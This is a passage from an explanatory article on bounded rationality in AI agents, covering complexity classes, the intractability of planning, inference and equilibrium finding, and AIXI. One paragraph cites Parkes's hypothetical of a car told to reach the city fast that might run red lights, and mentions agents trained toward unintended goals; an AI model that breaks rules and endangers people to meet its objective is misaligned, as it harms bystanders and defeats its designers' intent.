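# Bounded Rationality in AI Agents: Which Decisions Are Intractable, and How to Model Departures from Optimal Choice

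## Rational agents and the cost of computing a best action

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when information, time and computing power are limited. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term to correct economic models in which people always find the best option. He proposed that they instead settle for one that is good enough. The idea has since spread to psychology, political science and computer science. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because an AI agent is a program, and a program needs a certain number of steps to reach a decision. Even with exact goals and a perfect description of its world, an agent may run out of time before it finds its best action.

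Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the number of steps or the amount of memory needed to solve them. A separate literature, mostly from economics, game theory and cognitive science, mathematically models what a limited agent does when it cannot find the best action. Both use an unlimited agent as the point of comparison.

### The rational agent

A rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs and preferences. Utility is a number that stands for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

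EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between two roads. The bypass takes 30 minutes with probability 0.8 and 80 minutes with probability 0.2, for an average of 40 minutes. The old road always takes 45. If the robot cares only about average time, it should take the bypass. If there is also a deadline at 60 minutes, and missing it is as bad as 50 extra minutes on the road, the bypass's average rises to the equivalent of 50 minutes and the old road is better. The travel times are the same in both cases, so the best choice also depends on the robot's preferences.

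Economists adopted this rule because it yields a definite prediction from what people want and believe, without an account of how they think. It also has a logical foundation. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as though maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Actually carrying out this maximization would take a good deal of computation. *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations* (Rust, 1997) describes the standard hypothesis as holding that people behave "as if" they had carried out the vast number of computations that economic theory implies.

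AI researchers used the rule differently, to state an objective without specifying a method and to judge any program by how well it met that objective. In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman argued in *Science* that economic models of rationality might therefore describe AI systems better than they had described people. They called the perfectly rational AI *machina economicus*, the artificial counterpart of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

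In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes explained that emotion and social influence sway human decisions, whereas a well-designed algorithm need not be subject to either. He pointed to internet advertising, where artificial agents already trade under rules that economists would recognize. Search engines ask advertisers for their budgets and goals, and supply the algorithms to serve them. Such rules follow a principle from economic theory that a designer can consider only markets where it is in each participant's interest to report their preferences truthfully. The reasoning behind this principle assumes that participants can work out what is in their interest.

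Parkes and Wellman did not expect AI systems to be fully rational, however. Parkes said that agents in complex settings reach an "intractability limit", and that perfect rationality will almost surely be unattainable in many of these settings. Researchers had by then effectively solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, so a program could play it with what Parkes called perfect rationality, but this took decades of work and covered only a restricted two-player game. Modeling an agent past the limit requires modeling its deviations, the differences between what it does and what a rational agent with the same goals and information would do. Some deviations are systematic, meaning that they recur in a predictable direction. Psychologists and economists have many models of systematic human error, but these came from experiments on people, and a program short of computing time may not err in the same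 way. Parkes left the matter open and suggested that *machina economicus* may need its own economic theories.

### The vocabulary of complexity

Parkes described the problems beyond the limit as "things we know cannot be solved optimally", but complexity theorists know this only with qualifications.

Complexity theorists classify whole problems rather than single instances. A problem such as finding the shortest tour through a set of sites has infinitely many instances, one for each set of sites and distances. The size of an instance is the length of its description, for example in bits. A world of 60 on-off switches has 2⁶⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸, but its description may fit on a page. A planning method that visits each state once therefore takes time proportional to the number of states but exponential in the size of the instance.

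An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. By contrast, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps runs in exponential time, and its work doubles each time *n* increases by one. Complexity theorists treat polynomial-time algorithms as efficient. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) defends this convention on largely empirical grounds, while granting that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be far faster in practice than one taking *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Polynomial time has coincided with "efficient in practice" often enough for the convention to be useful, and the dividing line stays in place under almost any change in the details of the machine.

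The step count is for the worst case, meaning the slowest instance of each size. A problem is intractable if no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, so one family of hard instances is enough, even if the rest are easy. Some intractability results are proved outright, and others depend on a stated assumption.

Seven classes of problems recur in the study of planning, inference and games.

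| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time | Finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map |
| NP | Yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time | Is there a tour of these sites no longer than 100 km? |
| PP | Questions about whether more than half of all candidates pass a test that runs in polynomial time | Do more than half of the true-or-false assignments make this logical formula true? |
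| PPAD | Search problems in which a solution must exist, because a path through a vast network has a known start and so must have an end | Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game: a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only their own |
| PSPACE | Problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs | Which player can force a win from this position in Hex, on a board of any size? |
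| EXPTIME (or EXP) | Problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time | The same question for chess on a board of any size, with no limit on the number of moves |
| NEXP | Yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in exponential time | A short program generates a network with exponentially many nodes: can three colours mark the nodes so that no two neighbours match? |

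Apart from PPAD, each class in the table contains the one above it. PPAD ranks low in difficulty because a fast method for all NP problems would also solve every problem in PPAD.

Researchers compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which translate one problem into another to show that the second is at least as hard as the first. The translation must run in polynomial time, and the answer to the translated instance must always match the answer to the original. For example, one problem asks whether a route along the roads of a map can pass through each of its *n* towns exactly once. To turn this into a question about tours, the reduction sets the distance between two towns at 1 if a road joins them directly and at 2 if not. It then adds an imaginary town at distance 1 from all the others and asks for a tour of total length *n* + 1. Such a tour has *n* + 1 legs, so every leg must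 have length 1. Removing the imaginary town therefore leaves a route that uses only real roads. A fast method for the tour problem would thus give a fast method for the road-map problem.

To show that a new problem is hard, one must translate a problem already known to be hard *into* it; a translation the other way shows only that the new problem is no harder than the old one. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the chain of five reductions by which Richard Karp proved in 1972 that the tour problem is NP-complete. The chain starts from the satisfiability of logical formulas and ends with the step from routes to tours. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies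 the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent in the sense that either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows only that it is intractable if P differs from NP, a question still open in December 2026. EXPTIME-complete problems are intractable whether or not P differs from NP. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve strictly more problems when they have substantially more time. In outline, if a fast program could always work out a slower program's answer, someone could write a program that computes its own answer in advance and then gives a different one, which is a contradiction. It follows that P differs from EXPTIME, so chess generalized to boards of any size, which is EXPTIME-complete when there is no limit on moves, is intractable, as is every NEXP-complete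 problem.

Hardness results for PP, PPAD and PSPACE also depend on unproven assumptions, some safer than others. If P differs from NP, it also differs from PP and PSPACE, because both contain NP. A hardness result for PSPACE therefore needs a weaker assumption than one for NP, and Aaronson calls the assumption that P differs from PSPACE "extremely secure" by the standards of the field. But PPAD problems could all be easy even if P and NP differ, so PPAD-hardness is somewhat weaker evidence than NP-hardness that no fast algorithm exists.

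### Why a large search space is not yet hardness

A large number of options does not by itself show that an agent cannot optimize, though informal arguments often rest on it. The tour problem shows why. Suppose a robot leaves a depot, visits 20 sites and returns. It can visit the sites in 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1 orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to check them all.

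Most of that work is redundant. A robot that has covered sites A, B and C and now stands at C has the same choices left whether it went to A or to B first, so it needs to remember only the shorter of the two routes. Dynamic programming, the technique of solving small subproblems once and storing the answers, exploits this. For every set *S* of sites and every site *j* in it, let L(*S*, *j*) be the length of the shortest route that starts at the depot, covers *S* and ends at *j*. If *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between two sites, then for any set of two or more sites

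L(*S*, *j*) = the minimum, over all other sites *i* in *S*, of L(*S* without *j*, *i*) + *d*(*i*, *j*).

The computer fills in this table from the smallest sets to the largest, then adds the trip back to the depot. There are 2ⁿ sets, at most *n* possible last sites for each, and at most *n* candidates for the site before it, so the computation takes at most *n*² × 2ⁿ steps, or about 4 × 10⁸ for 20 sites. At a billion steps a second, that takes less than half a second instead of 77 years, and the answer is still optimal.

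The growth is nonetheless exponential. At the same speed, 30 sites take about 16 minutes, 40 sites take 20 days and 60 sites take roughly 130,000 years. Nobody has found a method that does fundamentally better on every instance. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a much faster algorithm for a family of satisfiability problems, but Fortnow noted (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best algorithms for the tour problem still take roughly 2ⁿ time. Translating tours into logical formulas adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

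The problem of assigning 20 jobs to 20 robots at the lowest total cost has exactly as many candidate solutions as the tour, 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Yet standard methods solve it in a number of steps on the order of *n*³, about 8,000 for 20 jobs and 216,000 for 60, so the assignment problem is in P. The two problems differ in whether their structure allows a shortcut that keeps working as instances grow, which can't be inferred from the number of candidates.

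Good tools can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of the tour problem despite its NP-completeness, as Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025). But Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed sets of points in the plane on which the running time of Concorde, a specialized program for finding optimal tours, grows exponentially. The standard model behind such programs needs extra constraints to rule out "solutions" made of several separate loops, and on these instances the necessary number of constraints also grows exponentially.

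### Three sources of deviation

Limited computation is only one possible reason for an agent to choose a suboptimal action. The agent may instead have lacked information, or its training may have given it goals or habits its designers did not intend.

An agent can be fully rational while missing information, because the rational-agent rule refers to the agent's beliefs. A poker player who makes the best bet given the visible cards, and then loses to a hidden one, has not deviated from the rule. Economists long treated missing information as the main obstacle to good large-scale decisions. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the facts scattered through an economy, but he foresaw no particular difficulty in the calculation once the facts were gathered. Oskar Lange, who favoured planning, thought a computer would solve the equations in less than a second. Rust separates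 the problem of gathering facts from the problem of calculation, and asks whether the calculations are feasible even for someone who has the facts.

Limits on information and limits on computation can interact, though. Rust describes a team problem that John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans analysed in 1985. Two agents each receive a private signal and choose an action, and they share a cost function that depends on both signals and both actions. If they can pool their signals, finding the best policy is easy. With ten possible signals and three actions each, it takes at most 900 evaluations. Otherwise, each agent needs a rule that assigns an action to every possible signal, and there are about 3.5 billion pairs of rules. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard, but Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that the problem with private signals is NP-hard. A team is still fully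 rational if it uses the best pair of rules without sharing signals, but it departs from full rationality if it settles for a worse pair because the search took too long.

If training gives an agent an unintended goal and the agent pursues it well, the agent still obeys the rational-agent rule. It seems to deviate only to an observer who assumes it has the goal its designers intended. Even the intended goal can produce surprising behavior. Parkes told Harvard SEAS that a car instructed to reach the city as quickly as possible might run red lights after weighing the chance of getting caught. By contrast, a habit of picking the first option in a list, regardless of its value, is a true deviation, and it can appear in choices so simple that computing power is no constraint.

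These cases may look alike from the outside. A robot that takes a needlessly long route may have an outdated map, may have stopped its search early, or may have learned a preference for motorways in training. More computing time would shorten the route only if the search had stopped early.

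## Planning and inference: the hardness of deciding alone

The time a robot needs to find its best plan depends on how much of its world it can see and on how that world is described to it.

### Planning with a visible state

The standard model of planning when actions have random outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and an expected reward R(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. The agent always sees the current state. A policy gives an action for every state and every number of remaining steps, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

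Dynamic programming, which shortened the search for tours, makes this problem easy. Let V(*s*, *k*) be the highest expected reward that the agent can still collect from state *s* with *k* steps left. With no steps left it is zero, and otherwise

V(*s*, *k*) = the maximum, over all actions *a*, of R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*, *k* − 1).

The computer fills in the values for one remaining step, then for two, and so on. Each round sums over every possible next state for every action in every state. A world with 1,000 states and 4 actions therefore takes about 4 million operations per round, or 200 million for a 50-step plan. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, give a similar polynomial bound for tasks that never end, if the agent discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995),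 in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, argued that large MDPs still needed faster practical algorithms.

All these bounds are polynomial in the number of *states*, but in practice a planner rarely receives a list of states. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, notes that very large applications are best described by variables, with a rule for each action that gives its preconditions and effects. For the world of 60 on-off switches and 10¹⁸ states, each round of the method above would take more than 10³⁶ operations. Ruling out every fast method, rather than just this one, requires a reduction.

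The reduction uses the switches as computer memory. Any program that runs in *n* bits of memory can be turned into a planning problem with one switch for each bit and actions that each carry out one step of the program. The goal is any state in which the program has answered "yes". A plan that reaches the goal exists exactly when the program answers "yes", so a planner could settle every question in PSPACE. Boutilier and colleagues report Tom Bylander's 1994 proof that this deterministic problem is PSPACE-complete, and that it is still NP-complete when each action has only one precondition and one effect.

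Chance makes the problem harder still, because a plan guaranteed to succeed must specify what to do after every random outcome, just as a winning chess strategy must cover every reply. Boutilier and colleagues report that planning with random effects is EXPTIME-complete. Like chess on boards of any size, it is therefore intractable whether or not P equals NP.

### Planning with a hidden state

In a partially observable decision process (POMDP), the agent acts over time without seeing the full state. After each action it receives an observation *o*, with a probability O(*o* | *a*, *s′*) that depends on the action and on the new state. A delivery robot might hear distant traffic, for example, without knowing whether the road ahead is blocked. The agent can summarize what it has learned in a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state, and update it by Bayes' rule:

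b′(*s′*) ∝ O(*o* | *a*, *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × b(*s*)

The sum is over the previous states, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

An agent's best action depends on everything it has observed so far, so a complete plan is a tree, with a first action and then a smaller plan for each possible observation. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 one-step plans. A two-step plan combines one of 2 first actions with a one-step plan for each observation, which makes 2 × 2² = 8. Each further step squares the count and doubles the result, giving 128 plans at three steps, 32,768 at four, and 2³¹, or about two billion, at five. At ten steps there are 2¹⁰²³. In general, with *U* actions and *Y* observations, *N* plans for the remaining steps become *U* × *N*^*Y* plans when the agent has one more step (Krishnamurthy, 2015, *Structural Results for Partially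 Observed Markov Decision Processes*).

Planning algorithms can discard many of these trees early, so the count alone doesn't prove that planning is hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that planning a limited number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, even when every state is listed in a table.

Their reduction starts from logical formulas that alternate "for every" and "there is", such as "for every *x* there is a *y* such that (*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or not *y*)". This one is true, because *y* can always be the opposite of *x*. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. In the planning problem built from a formula, chance first picks one of the bracketed clauses and hides the choice from the agent. The variables are then set in order. A coin sets each "for every" variable while the agent watches, and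 the agent sets each "there is" variable. The agent earns a reward at the end if the hidden clause is true. A policy guarantees the reward only if it makes every clause true however the coins fall, and such a policy exists exactly when the formula is true.

In the example, the agent wins every time by setting *y* opposite to *x*. If the order is reversed, the formula "there is a *y* such that for every *x*…" is false, and an agent that must set *y* before the coin sets *x* loses a quarter of the time whatever it does. But if this agent could see which clause chance had picked, it could choose *y* to suit that clause and always win, although the formula is false. Because the clause is hidden, the agent has to satisfy all the clauses at once, and this makes the problem hard. The number of states is still small, since a state has to record only the hidden clause, the next variable and whether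 the clause is already true. A formula with 100 clauses and 50 variables needs about 10,000 states, and dynamic programming would easily handle an MDP of that size.

POMDP planning is thus intractable if P differs from PSPACE. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it stays PSPACE-complete even when actions can't alter the hidden state and only gather information about it. Accepting a nearly optimal plan doesn't help in general, since Lusena and colleagues (1999) report in *My Brain is Full* that a polynomial-time algorithm with a guaranteed approximation exists only if P equals PSPACE. Limiting the agent to policies with little memory lowers the difficulty from PSPACE-hard to NP-hard, which is still intractable if P differs from NP. Planning is harder still for several agents who observe different things.

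### Plans with no time limit

If an agent plans for a fixed deadline, it has a finite number of possible plans and could check them all given unlimited computing time. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that planning without a deadline can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given expected reward. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, and the result holds for average reward and for total reward with or without discounting.

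The proof builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable in 1936. The proof concerns an agent that learns nothing from its observations, so its plan is a list of actions. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, explains the central step, which Anne Condon and Richard Lipton devised in 1989. A probabilistic finite automaton is a device with finitely many states that reads symbols one by one and moves between states at random. In planning terms, the symbols are the agent's actions, the automaton's state is the hidden state of the world, and the goal is for the automaton to accept.

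A machine with a finite program and two counters can imitate any computer. The plan must record the machine's run, including the counter values at every step until it halts. The automaton can check most of this record directly, but it uses coin flips to compare each counter value with the next, because its memory is finite and the counters can grow without limit.

Suppose the automaton reads *i* copies of one symbol and then *j* copies of another, and must test whether *i* = *j*. It flips a red coin 2*i* times, an orange coin 2*j* times, and a blue and a green coin *i* + *j* times each. If *i* = *j*, all four coins are flipped the same number of times, so an unbroken run of heads is as likely in the red-orange pair as in the blue-green pair. If *i* = 10 and *j* = 22, the red coin is flipped only 20 times and the blue and green coins 32 times each, so an unbroken run is about 2,000 times as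 likely in the red-orange pair. Smaller differences between *i* and *j* are harder to detect this way, so the automaton also tracks the difference modulo 12, which catches any difference that is not a multiple of 12. It needs to remember only a remainder and which coins have shown tails.

The automaton runs such a test on each pair of successive counter values. A record gets the verdict "correct" if only the blue-green pair has an unbroken run in every test, and "incorrect" if only the red-orange pair does. Both verdicts are extremely rare, so the plan must repeat the record a vast number of times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" and rejects after ten "incorrect" verdicts. For a genuine record the two verdicts are equally likely, so the chance of ten "incorrect" verdicts before any "correct" one is 1 in 1,024, and a long enough plan succeeds with a probability above 0.99. If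 the machine never halts, every record is false, "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct", and no plan succeeds with a probability above 0.01. An algorithm that could always determine whether a good plan exists would therefore solve the halting problem. Because 0.99 and 0.01 are so far apart, no algorithm can reliably give even a rough estimate of the best achievable success probability.

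The plans in this proof are extremely long. Rote estimates that a run of *m* steps needs roughly 5 × 4^(*m*²) repetitions, or about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten steps. The world, however, can be small. In a sequel, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2025), Rote constructed a single seven-state automaton for which the problem is undecidable when only the probabilities of the starting states vary.

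Discounting makes it possible, in principle, to compute a nearly optimal plan. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, everything after step 200 adds less than 0.001 to the total, so an agent can come within 0.001 of the optimum by planning 200 steps ahead. However, the number of plans is again enormous, and no algorithm can always determine whether the exact optimum is above a given threshold.

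### Why nobody can compute AIXI

A POMDP planner at least knows the rules of its world. AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, does not. It acts in cycles, receiving an observation and a reward after each action, and it considers every environment that a program could generate, in a broad sense that includes programs which may stop responding. Each environment ν gets a prior weight *w*(ν), which is larger for environments with shorter programs. AIXI predicts with the weighted mixture

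ξ = Σ *w*(ν) × ν

and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. It is a rational agent with extremely broad beliefs.

The mixture is incomputable because of the halting problem. To calculate the probability of a sequence of observations, AIXI must determine which programs would produce it. A computer can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one when it produces the sequence, so the running total approaches the right value from below. But a program that has not yet produced the sequence may do so later or may run forever, and no algorithm can always determine which.

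An anytime algorithm can still approximate some incomputable quantities. It can stop at any moment with a provisional answer, and its answers converge on the right one, though nobody can tell when they are close. Leike and Hutter proved that no such algorithm exists for AIXI as originally defined with an infinite horizon. One obstacle is that two actions may have equal value. Either would do, but no algorithm can always detect the tie, and a program that compares ever-better estimates may switch between them forever. The other obstacle is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which the environment keeps responding forever, and no finite computation can confirm that it will.

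Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by changing the definition of value and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is still incomputable, but it has an anytime algorithm. If an agent knows its environment and can compute the environment's probabilities, it can also compute an action within ε of the best. So AIXI is incomputable mainly because of its beliefs about all possible programs, and less because of its planning.

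### Inference in Bayesian networks

Forming correct beliefs is also hard in finite models whose rules the agent knows completely. AI systems often represent such models as Bayesian networks, which link each variable to the few others that directly influence it and give its probabilities for each combination of their values. With 60 true-or-false variables, each depending on at most three others, 480 numbers can describe a probability distribution over 2⁶⁰ combinations. Inference means calculating the probability of one variable, usually given the observed values of some others.

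*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) reviews the classical hardness results. In 1990 Gregory Cooper showed that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A network can encode a logical formula by representing each of the formula's variables as a fair coin and adding nodes that compute whether each clause, and then the whole formula, is true. The probability that the last node is true is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. The formula is satisfiable exactly when this probability is above zero, so a fast method of exact inference would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

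Multiplying the exact probability by the number of assignments also gives the number that satisfy the formula. Dan Roth connected a broad class of reasoning tasks to this counting problem in 1996. Even deciding whether the probability exceeds one half is PP-complete. Evaluating a plan involves the same kind of calculation. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk found in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (1997) that computing how well even a given plan will do is PP-complete when variables describe the world.

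Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true probability is zero only when that probability is zero, so an agent could use it to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. A fixed margin of error, such as 0.4, is easier to achieve when the agent has observed no values, because it can simulate the network many times and count the results. This method fails when the agent must condition on a rare event, because almost none of the simulations contain it.

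To see why no other fast method can replace simulation here, suppose that one always estimates conditional probabilities to within 0.4. We can use it to estimate the probability that the first variable is true, given that the whole formula is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the true probability is above zero, so some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment makes it false. We fix the variable to that value and repeat the process for the next one. Once every variable is fixed, we have a satisfying assignment if one exists, which we can check quickly. Both kinds of approximation are therefore intractable if P differs from NP.

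### A simple decision with a hard signal

In these results the world contains many variables. Liu studied the case where there are only a few fixed states, actions and utilities, and the only difficulty is interpreting a signal. For example, a drug regulator may know exactly how a trial and its laboratory procedures produce a test result, but have no table showing how likely each result is for a safe or an unsafe drug.

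In Liu's model, the agent receives a signal and a description of the process that generated it. The process is a circuit, in effect a short program, that takes the true state and some random bits and outputs the signal. The instance size is the length of this description plus the length of the signal. The agent can easily simulate the process, but calculating the probability of a particular signal may require summing over exponentially many settings of the random bits.

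Suppose the drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the regulator's utilities are these:

| Action | Drug is safe | Drug is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 4 |
| Reject | 6 | 10 |

Approving is better if the probability that the drug is safe exceeds 0.6, and rejecting is better if it is lower.

Liu proved that, if P differs from PP, a polynomial-time method can always choose the best action if and only if one action is best in every state. The agent can then take that action without looking at the signal. No single action is best in every state for the regulator, so no polynomial-time method makes the best choice for every possible test.

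The proof needs only two signals, say a blue light and a white one. Take a logical formula and let *z* be the share of assignments that satisfy it. The test picks an assignment at random. If the assignment fails to satisfy the formula, the blue light comes on with probability 5/8, whether or not the drug is safe. If it satisfies the formula, the blue light comes on with probability 7/8 for a safe drug and 3/8 for an unsafe one. Bayes' rule then gives

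P(safe | blue) = 0.5 + 0.2 × *z*.

This probability exceeds 0.6 exactly when *z* exceeds one half. After a blue light, the regulator should therefore approve if most assignments satisfy the formula and reject if most do not, and telling these cases apart is PP-complete. (Liu slightly alters the formula's share so that it never equals one half.) The same construction works for any fixed set of states, actions and utilities in which no single action is always best. It needs only two beliefs on either side of a point where the best action changes, and a test that mixes them in proportion to *z*.

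Some tests remain easy to interpret under the theorem, such as those that come with a table of likelihoods. The hard tests are designed to contain a hard formula, and in those tests the probability of safety can differ from 0.6 by an amount that shrinks exponentially as the formula gains variables. An agent might seem able to avoid the difficulty by tolerating small losses.

Liu's second theorem rules out this workaround if the agent must do reasonably well after *every* signal. Always rejecting gives the regulator at least 60% of the best available utility in both states, since 6 is 60% of 10. Unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee a higher percentage after every signal. In general, the limit is the best percentage that one fixed action can guarantee in every state.

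Suppose a fast method guaranteed 61%. We could then give it a problem built from two formulas, in which the blue light comes on for a safe drug if a random assignment satisfies the first formula, and for an unsafe drug if it satisfies the second. If only the first formula is satisfiable, a blue light proves that the drug is safe, and rejecting it would yield only 60%. So if the method rejects the drug after a blue light, the first formula cannot be the only satisfiable one, and we can safely discard it. If the method approves the drug, we can discard the second formula for the same reason, since approving an unsafe drug yields only 40%.

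This gives a fast way to solve the satisfiability problem. Setting the first variable of a formula to true and then to false produces two shorter formulas. The method discards one of them, and the process repeats with the next variable until one assignment is left. As in Dagum and Luby's argument, that assignment satisfies the original formula if any assignment does. Choosing at random raises the limit somewhat. A regulator who approves 40% of the time gets an expected 7.6 in either state, or 76% of the best. Doing better than that is intractable if NP differs from RP, the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes".

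An agent might instead accept poor choices after a few signals, as long as it does well on average. Always rejecting gives the regulator an average of 8, compared with 10 for someone who knows the state, so ignoring the signal secures 80% of the best average. Liu showed that guaranteeing more than this for every possible test is still intractable, even for methods that use randomness, but the proof needs a stronger assumption, BPP ≠ SZK. BPP contains the problems that a fast randomized algorithm answers correctly at least two-thirds of the time. One of the hardest problems in SZK is to tell whether two given random processes produce almost the same outputs or clearly different ones. In the proof, the signal is an output from one process if the drug is safe and from the other if it is unsafe. If the processes differ clearly, the signal nearly reveals the state and the regulator can average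 nearly 10. If they are almost the same, nobody can average much more than 8. A fast method that guaranteed more than 80% could therefore be used to solve the SZK problem, by simulating many of its decisions and measuring the average. Many cryptographers rely on BPP ≠ SZK, because several encryption systems would be insecure if it were false.

That last proof uses exponentially many possible signals, but simple sampling works when there are few. The agent simulates the test many times for each state, counts how often each signal appears, and picks the action that would have done best in the simulated cases. Liu's bound on the number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of signals. For the regulator to get at least 95% of the best average with 99% confidence, about 7,650 simulations per state are enough for ten signals, and about 437,000 for a thousand. If the signal is a string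 of 100 arbitrary bits, the bound is far too large to be practical.

Sampling works even for the two-signal tests that no fast method can handle under the stricter standards. When the probability of safety is very close to 0.6, the agent may pick the wrong action, but the two actions are then almost equally good. When the blue light is so rare that it never appears in the simulations, a wrong response to it hardly affects the average. Sampling carries a small risk that the simulated cases are unrepresentative. It is not known whether a fast deterministic method could remove this risk when there are few signals, but Liu conjectures that one exists.

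## Games and auctions: the hardness of deciding among others

When an agent plans alone, the rules of its world stay the same whatever it decides. When other agents share that world, its best action depends on what they do, and theirs depend on what it does. Suppose two delivery robots reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and each must go or wait. A robot that waits gets 0. A robot that goes gets 4 if the other waits, but −6 if the other also goes, because they block each other. Each robot should go if the other waits and wait if the other goes, so the rules alone do not determine what either should do.

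Game theorists usually resolve this circularity with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The bridge game has three equilibria. In two, one robot goes and the other waits. In the third, each robot goes with probability 0.4, so going is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, the same as waiting. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomize in this way, but his proof does not provide a fast way to find one.

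### Equilibria that are easy to find

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Imagine a guard robot that can watch one of two gates while a thief tries one of them. Behind gate A the thief can take goods worth 1, and behind gate B goods worth 3, but gets nothing at a watched gate. If the guard watches gate A with probability *p*, the thief can expect 1 − *p* from gate A and 3*p* from gate B. The guard wants the larger of these to be as small as possible:

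minimize *v*, subject to 1 − *p* ≤ *v* and 3*p* ≤ *v*

The answer is *p* = 1/4, which limits the thief to 0.75 on average. The guard can work this out without predicting the thief's choice. The conditions are linear, meaning they only add up fixed multiples of the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The two-player poker game that researchers have solved is also zero-sum.

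Zero-sum games are harder to solve when two opponents move a token around a network with no time limit. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes quasi-polynomial-time algorithms for three families of these games (mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games). The exponent in a quasi-polynomial running time grows with the instance size, but only as fast as some power of its logarithm.

Correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, are also tractable, even when the players' interests are not opposed. A signal, such as a traffic light, privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. At the bridge, a light that lets each robot go first half the time gives each an average payoff of 2. A robot with a green light would lose 4 by waiting, and one with a red light would lose 6 by going.

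Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the signal recommends *a* to the first robot and *b* to the second, and let *u* be the first robot's utility. The first robot has no reason to disobey if, for every recommendation *a* and every alternative *a′*,

Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) × (*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a′*, *b*)) ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the second robot's actions *b*. This condition is linear in the unknown probabilities, and so is the matching one for the second robot. A linear program can therefore find a correlated equilibrium, and even the one with the highest total payoff. A Nash equilibrium must meet the same conditions, but the players randomize independently, so *p*(*a*, *b*) has to be the product of two unknown probabilities. The problem is then no longer linear.

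### Following a line to its end

In a two-player game, the hard part of finding a Nash equilibrium is working out which actions each player uses with positive probability. Once these are known, the probabilities can be found by solving linear conditions, which require that the actions a player uses be equally good and that no other action be better. If each player has 20 actions, there are about 10¹² possible combinations of the two players' sets of used actions.

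Complexity theorists use the class PPAD, which contains the search problems that reduce to a problem called End-of-a-Line, to argue that no efficient algorithm exists for finding an equilibrium. NP-hardness doesn't suit this purpose because every game has an equilibrium. If finding one were NP-hard, an unsatisfiable logical formula could be translated into a game whose equilibrium would be short, checkable evidence that the formula is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists doubt that such evidence always exists.

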